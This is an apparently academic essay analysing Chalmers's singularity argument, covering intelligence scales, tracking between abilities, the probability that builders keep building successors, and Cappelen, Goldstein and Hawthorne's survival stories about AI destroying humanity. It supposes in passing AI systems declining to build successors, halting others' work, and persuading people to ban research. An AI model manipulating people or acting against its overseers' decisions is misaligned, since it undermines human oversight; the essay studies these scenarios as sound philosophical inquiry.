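Suppose the most intelligent human scores 1 on some scale, each machine scores 10% more than its creator, and a score of 100 counts as superintelligence. The 49th machine is the first to reach it. A logarithmic scale that replaces each score with its base-10 logarithm plus 1 still gives the human a 1 and ranks the machines in the same order, but a tenfold rise on the original scale adds only one point. A capped scale that replaces each score s with 2s/(s + 1) also preserves the ranking, but no score ever reaches 2.

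| Scale | Most intelligent human | 49th machine | Machines needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 107 | 49 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 3.03 | 2,392 |
| Capped | 1 | 1.98 | No number is enough |

The machines are the same in all three rows. If a new generation arrives every three months, premise 3 is true on the original scale, but reaching AI++ takes almost 600 years on the logarithmic scale and never happens on the capped scale.

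Chalmers accepts only scales that fit our intuitive judgments and on which a score of 100 means something we would reasonably call superintelligence. He could therefore say that the 49th machine is superintelligent whatever it scores, and that anyone who uses the logarithmic scale should lower the threshold to 3. That seems right, but then we have to judge what the 49th machine can do before we can set the threshold.

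Chalmers's comparison with a mouse is ambiguous for the same reason. If a mouse scores 0.01 on the original scale and the person scores 1, a machine "as far beyond" the person as the person is beyond the mouse could score 100, if "as far" means the same ratio, or 1.99, if it means the same difference in points. The chain passes 1.99 at the eighth machine.

A proponent can also choose a scale that makes proportionality true automatically. If he gives the first machine a score of 1.1 and multiplies by 1.1 for each successor, each machine will be 10% better than its creator by definition, even if real progress has almost stopped. The 49th machine would score 107 but might be hardly any better than the first. To support premise 3, he needs a single scale on which the gains hold steady and a high score is impressive.

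A scale that measures human intelligence well might not work for machines. Many psychologists believe that a "general intelligence" underlies human abilities, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Chalmers notes that these correlations may not hold in artificial systems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter.

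Thorstad thinks that anyone who proposes a singularity should first specify the quantity that will grow. He chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents, but this choice does not specify a scale.

### When one ability grows and another doesn't

Chalmers's version of the argument without intelligence uses a self-amplifying ability, G, and an ability that people care about, H. He calls the link between them tracking and defines two kinds. G *strictly tracks* another quantity, Q, if, whenever system a has more G than system b,

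Q(a)/Q(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

A system with twice the G must then have at least twice the Q. G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H you name, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds it. H may lag a long way behind, as long as enough G eventually raises it. The argument then has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, which requires it to strictly track the ability to create systems with G.
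2. G loosely tracks H in the systems descended from us.
3. So, absent defeaters, both G and H will rise far beyond human levels.

Premise 1 still has the problem of scale, because strict tracking compares ratios and can fail when G is switched to a logarithmic scale. Loose tracking survives the switch, but it allows very long delays. Suppose H rises by one point each time G rises tenfold, and G grows by 10% per generation. A hundredfold rise in H, from 1 to 100, then takes 2,392 generations, the same number as in the table, because the formula is the same. Chalmers's conclusion has no deadline, so it could still be true, but anyone who argues that H will explode within decades has to assume a tighter link between G and H.

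Denying the link altogether raises a correlation obstacle, which isn't a defeater and contradicts none of the three informal premises. For example, if we measure intelligence by programming ability, there could be AI, then AI+ and then AI++, as the premises predict, while the machines' ability at science levelled off at twice that of the best human scientist. In the formal version, however, the critic is denying premise 2.

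A defender might reasonably reply that programming was the wrong measure, because a machine that is mediocre at science isn't superintelligent in any ordinary sense. But this reply makes premise 3 a stronger claim. If intelligence includes programming, science and much else, the premise implies that these abilities will all rise together, which the critic can deny. A narrow measure makes the premise easier to defend than a broad one does, but also less interesting.

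Chalmers weakens the assumption in two ways. The link need hold only for some type of system that people can create and that creates more of its own type. And G need only correlate with the ability to *create* systems with H. In his example, where H is happiness, there is little reason to expect a brilliant designer to be happy, but it is somewhat more plausible that such a designer could create happy systems.

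Designers able to build a machine scientist would also have to choose to build one. If brilliant programmers could do so but never did, the lack of science would be due to a motivational defeater, whereas if they tried and no design worked, it would be due to a missing correlation. Both cases would look the same from outside, with excellent software but no new medicines.

### A willing builder at every step

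If each generation brings a 10% gain, somebody has to decide 49 times to build the next machine. Suppose that each time there is a 1% chance that the builder refuses, that one refusal ends the chain for good, and that the decisions are independent. The chance of reaching the 49th machine is

0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61.

A 1% risk at each step therefore becomes a 39% risk overall. A 90% chance of finishing would require a risk of refusal of about 0.2% at each step.

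The decisions may well not be independent. Chalmers expects the values of AI systems to influence the values of the systems they create. If every machine inherited its creator's willingness exactly, only the first decision would be in doubt, and the chance of finishing would be 99%. But more intelligent machines might be more likely to decide that successors are not in their interests. If the chance of refusal started at 1% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point each generation, the chance of finishing would be about 18%.

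A singularity proponent can reply that there will be more than one possible builder. If many companies, governments and machines can take the next step, only one of them needs to do so. Suppose there are ten at each step and each is as likely to refuse as to agree. The chance that all ten refuse is about 0.1%, so the chain has about a 95% chance of reaching the 49th machine, even though the builders are far more reluctant than in the first calculation. Chalmers warned about a single "rogue breakaway project" when discussing plans to delay AI until it is safer.

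But builders may also be able to stop one another, as Chalmers allows. Suppose again that there are ten systems at each step, and that any one of them could halt the work everywhere. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chain almost certainly fails.

| Situation at each step | Chance of reaching the 49th machine |
|---|---|
| One builder, with a 1% chance of refusing | 61% |
| Ten builders, each with a 50% chance of refusing, and one willing builder is enough | 95% |
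| Ten systems, each with a 1% chance of stopping everyone | 0.7% |

A forecaster needs to know whether it is easier for one builder to make the next machine against the others' wishes or for the others to prevent it. It also matters how alike the builders are. Ten copies of the same model would probably all agree or all refuse to build it, in which case they count as one builder.

Refusals and bans count as defeaters, so these figures do not affect the truth of premise 3 as Chalmers wrote it, but they do affect the probability of AI++ for anyone who drops the "absent defeaters" clause.

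### The superteacher

In the Berkeley teacher's parody of Good's argument, a superteacher trains even better teachers and a "teaching explosion" follows. The parody is a good way to test which unstated assumptions Good's argument depends on.

Several of the assumptions hold at least as well for teaching as for AI. Many teachers would be delighted to train someone better than themselves. Teaching also needs few resources compared with training an AI model. Teaching ability may be hard to measure, but it is probably no harder to measure than intelligence across people and machines.

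People have been training teachers for centuries, mostly without anyone trying to stop them, and there has been no explosion in teaching ability. Defeaters can't explain this, so a capacity must be missing. Chalmers doubts both that we could train the first superteacher and that proportionality holds for teaching.

The parody also assumes that skill at training teachers correlates with skill at teaching children. Without that correlation, its conclusion that "the results of current education would be left far behind" doesn't follow from the explosion, because someone who is excellent at training teachers might be no better than anyone else at teaching children algebra.

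Since the two arguments have the same form, anyone who accepts Good's and rejects the parody has to name an assumption that holds for machines but not for teachers. The obvious candidate is proportionality. The limits of pupils' brains may explain why teaching stops improving early, but they don't show that machine design will keep improving for 49 generations.

### Pigliucci's complaint

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York in 2009, before the paper came out, and objected to the "absent defeaters" clause itself. By his account, when someone asked what a defeater was, Chalmers said it was pretty much anything that people or nature could throw at the development of AI. Pigliucci complained that without a classification and analysis of defeaters, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

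The published definition of a defeater excludes missing capacities, and Chalmers also classified defeaters as situational or motivational. Pigliucci's charge would be right only if a defeater were anything that could keep AI from arriving. His paraphrase is also wrong to say that a defeater *proves* something. A more accurate version would be "X will happen unless something stops those who are able to bring it about", which is false if nobody is able to.

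Pigliucci was still right that the clause covers a lot. The list of possible disasters and changes in motivation is open-ended, the definition includes no estimate of how likely they are, and Chalmers left the status of resource limits open. Pigliucci also complained that G was an unspecified quantity. Chalmers's paper defines precisely what G would have to do, but offers programming ability only as a plausible candidate for G.

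### Survival stories

It is possible to do without the clause. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, examine an argument with two unqualified premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways in which humanity might survive. In two of them, AI never becomes extremely powerful, so the first premise is false:

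- *Technical plateau.* The science is too difficult.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research.

In the other two, the second premise is false. Under *alignment*, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. Under *oversight*, we can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

A ban therefore does to their first premise exactly what a scientific barrier does. In Chalmers's argument, a ban leaves every premise standing.

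| Obstacle | In the singularity argument | In the survival-stories argument |
|---|---|---|
| The science is too difficult | A premise is false | Technical plateau: premise one is false |
| A worldwide ban | Defeater | Cultural plateau: premise one is false |
| AI systems don't want to improve themselves and persuade people to ban the research | Defeater | Cultural plateau: premise one is false |
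| No way to compare the intelligence of different systems | AI+ and AI++ have no clear meaning | Grounds for a technical plateau |
| Too little funding | Could be either | Could be either kind of plateau |

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues leave the reader to classify cases like the last one, since science needs money, talent and suitable norms as well as true ideas. The classification matters little to their estimate of the probability of destruction, which they get by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the previous ones have failed. If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. Moving a funding shortage from one plateau to the other doesn't change the product.

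Cappelen and colleagues' argument also has fewer hidden assumptions about intelligence. By "extremely powerful" they mean able to threaten humanity's survival, and they think millions of merely human-level systems in control of weapons and much of the economy might be enough. So their argument doesn't need a scale that reaches 100 or a chain of 49 machines.

Their scheme treats a ban separately, so they have to say what it would take. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, and the whole world would have to agree to it even though each company and country could gain by breaking it. Their reasoning is similar to the reply that one willing builder is enough. Chalmers's argument sets all defeaters aside in a single clause, which makes it easy to overlook how hard some of them would be to bring about.

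The four stories also call for different responses. If there is a technical plateau, we need to do little to avoid destruction. Someone who hopes for a cultural plateau should use AI accidents to win support for a ban.

Chalmers's arrangement is better for anyone who wants to know what would happen if a ban ended. Learning only that AI will not become extremely powerful doesn't tell them whether it could. His premises concern what people and machines are able to do, so imposing or lifting a ban can't change whether they are true.

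Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk, who now have to explain how humanity will survive. That seems fair only if the list of survival stories is complete. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, doubts that it is. He imagines humanity surviving alongside many superhuman systems, none of which shares our goals, because each would stop any other from taking control. A catch-all story covering every other way of surviving would complete the list, but Dung points out that nobody can estimate its probability without some idea of what it contains.

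The clause "absent defeaters" covers every possible defeater, including those nobody has thought of, but a forecaster can put a probability only on the ones she has considered.

In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Dung's scenario as a fifth story. They agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They describe their four stories as one useful way of dividing up the future, not the only correct one.

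### The argument with every assumption numbered

To state the singularity argument as an unqualified prediction, a proponent has to replace the clause "absent defeaters" with separate premises, which are premises 6 to 9 in the version below. A critic who expects a ban now denies premise 9, just as she would deny the first premise of the survival-stories argument. Premise 10 is true by definition, and premise 11 adds the correlation that was missing from the original premises. The figures of 10% and 100 are illustrative.

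1. *Measure.* There is a scale of intelligence that covers people and machines and fits our intuitive judgments, and on which a score 100 times that of the most intelligent human means superintelligence.
2. *Equivalence.* Before long, people will be able to build AI.
3. *Extension.* Within decades of the first AI, somebody will be able to build a machine that scores at least 10% more than the most intelligent human.
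4. *Proportionality.* That machine, and each of the next 47 in the chain, will be able to build a machine that scores at least 10% more than itself.
5. *Pace.* The whole chain will take no more than decades.
6. *Will.* At every step, from the first AI to the 49th machine in the chain, at least one of those able to build the next machine will want to.
7. *Resources.* That builder will be able to get the chips, energy and money it needs.
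8. *No disaster.* No war, accident or other catastrophe will stop that builder.
9. *No prevention.* No person, government or machine will stop that builder either.
10. *Manifestation.* A builder that is able and willing to build a machine, has the resources and meets no interference will build it.
11. *Correlation.* A machine that scores 100 times as much as the most intelligent human will also far surpass people in the abilities they care about, such as science.
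12. So, before too long, there will be AI++, and it will far surpass people in those abilities.
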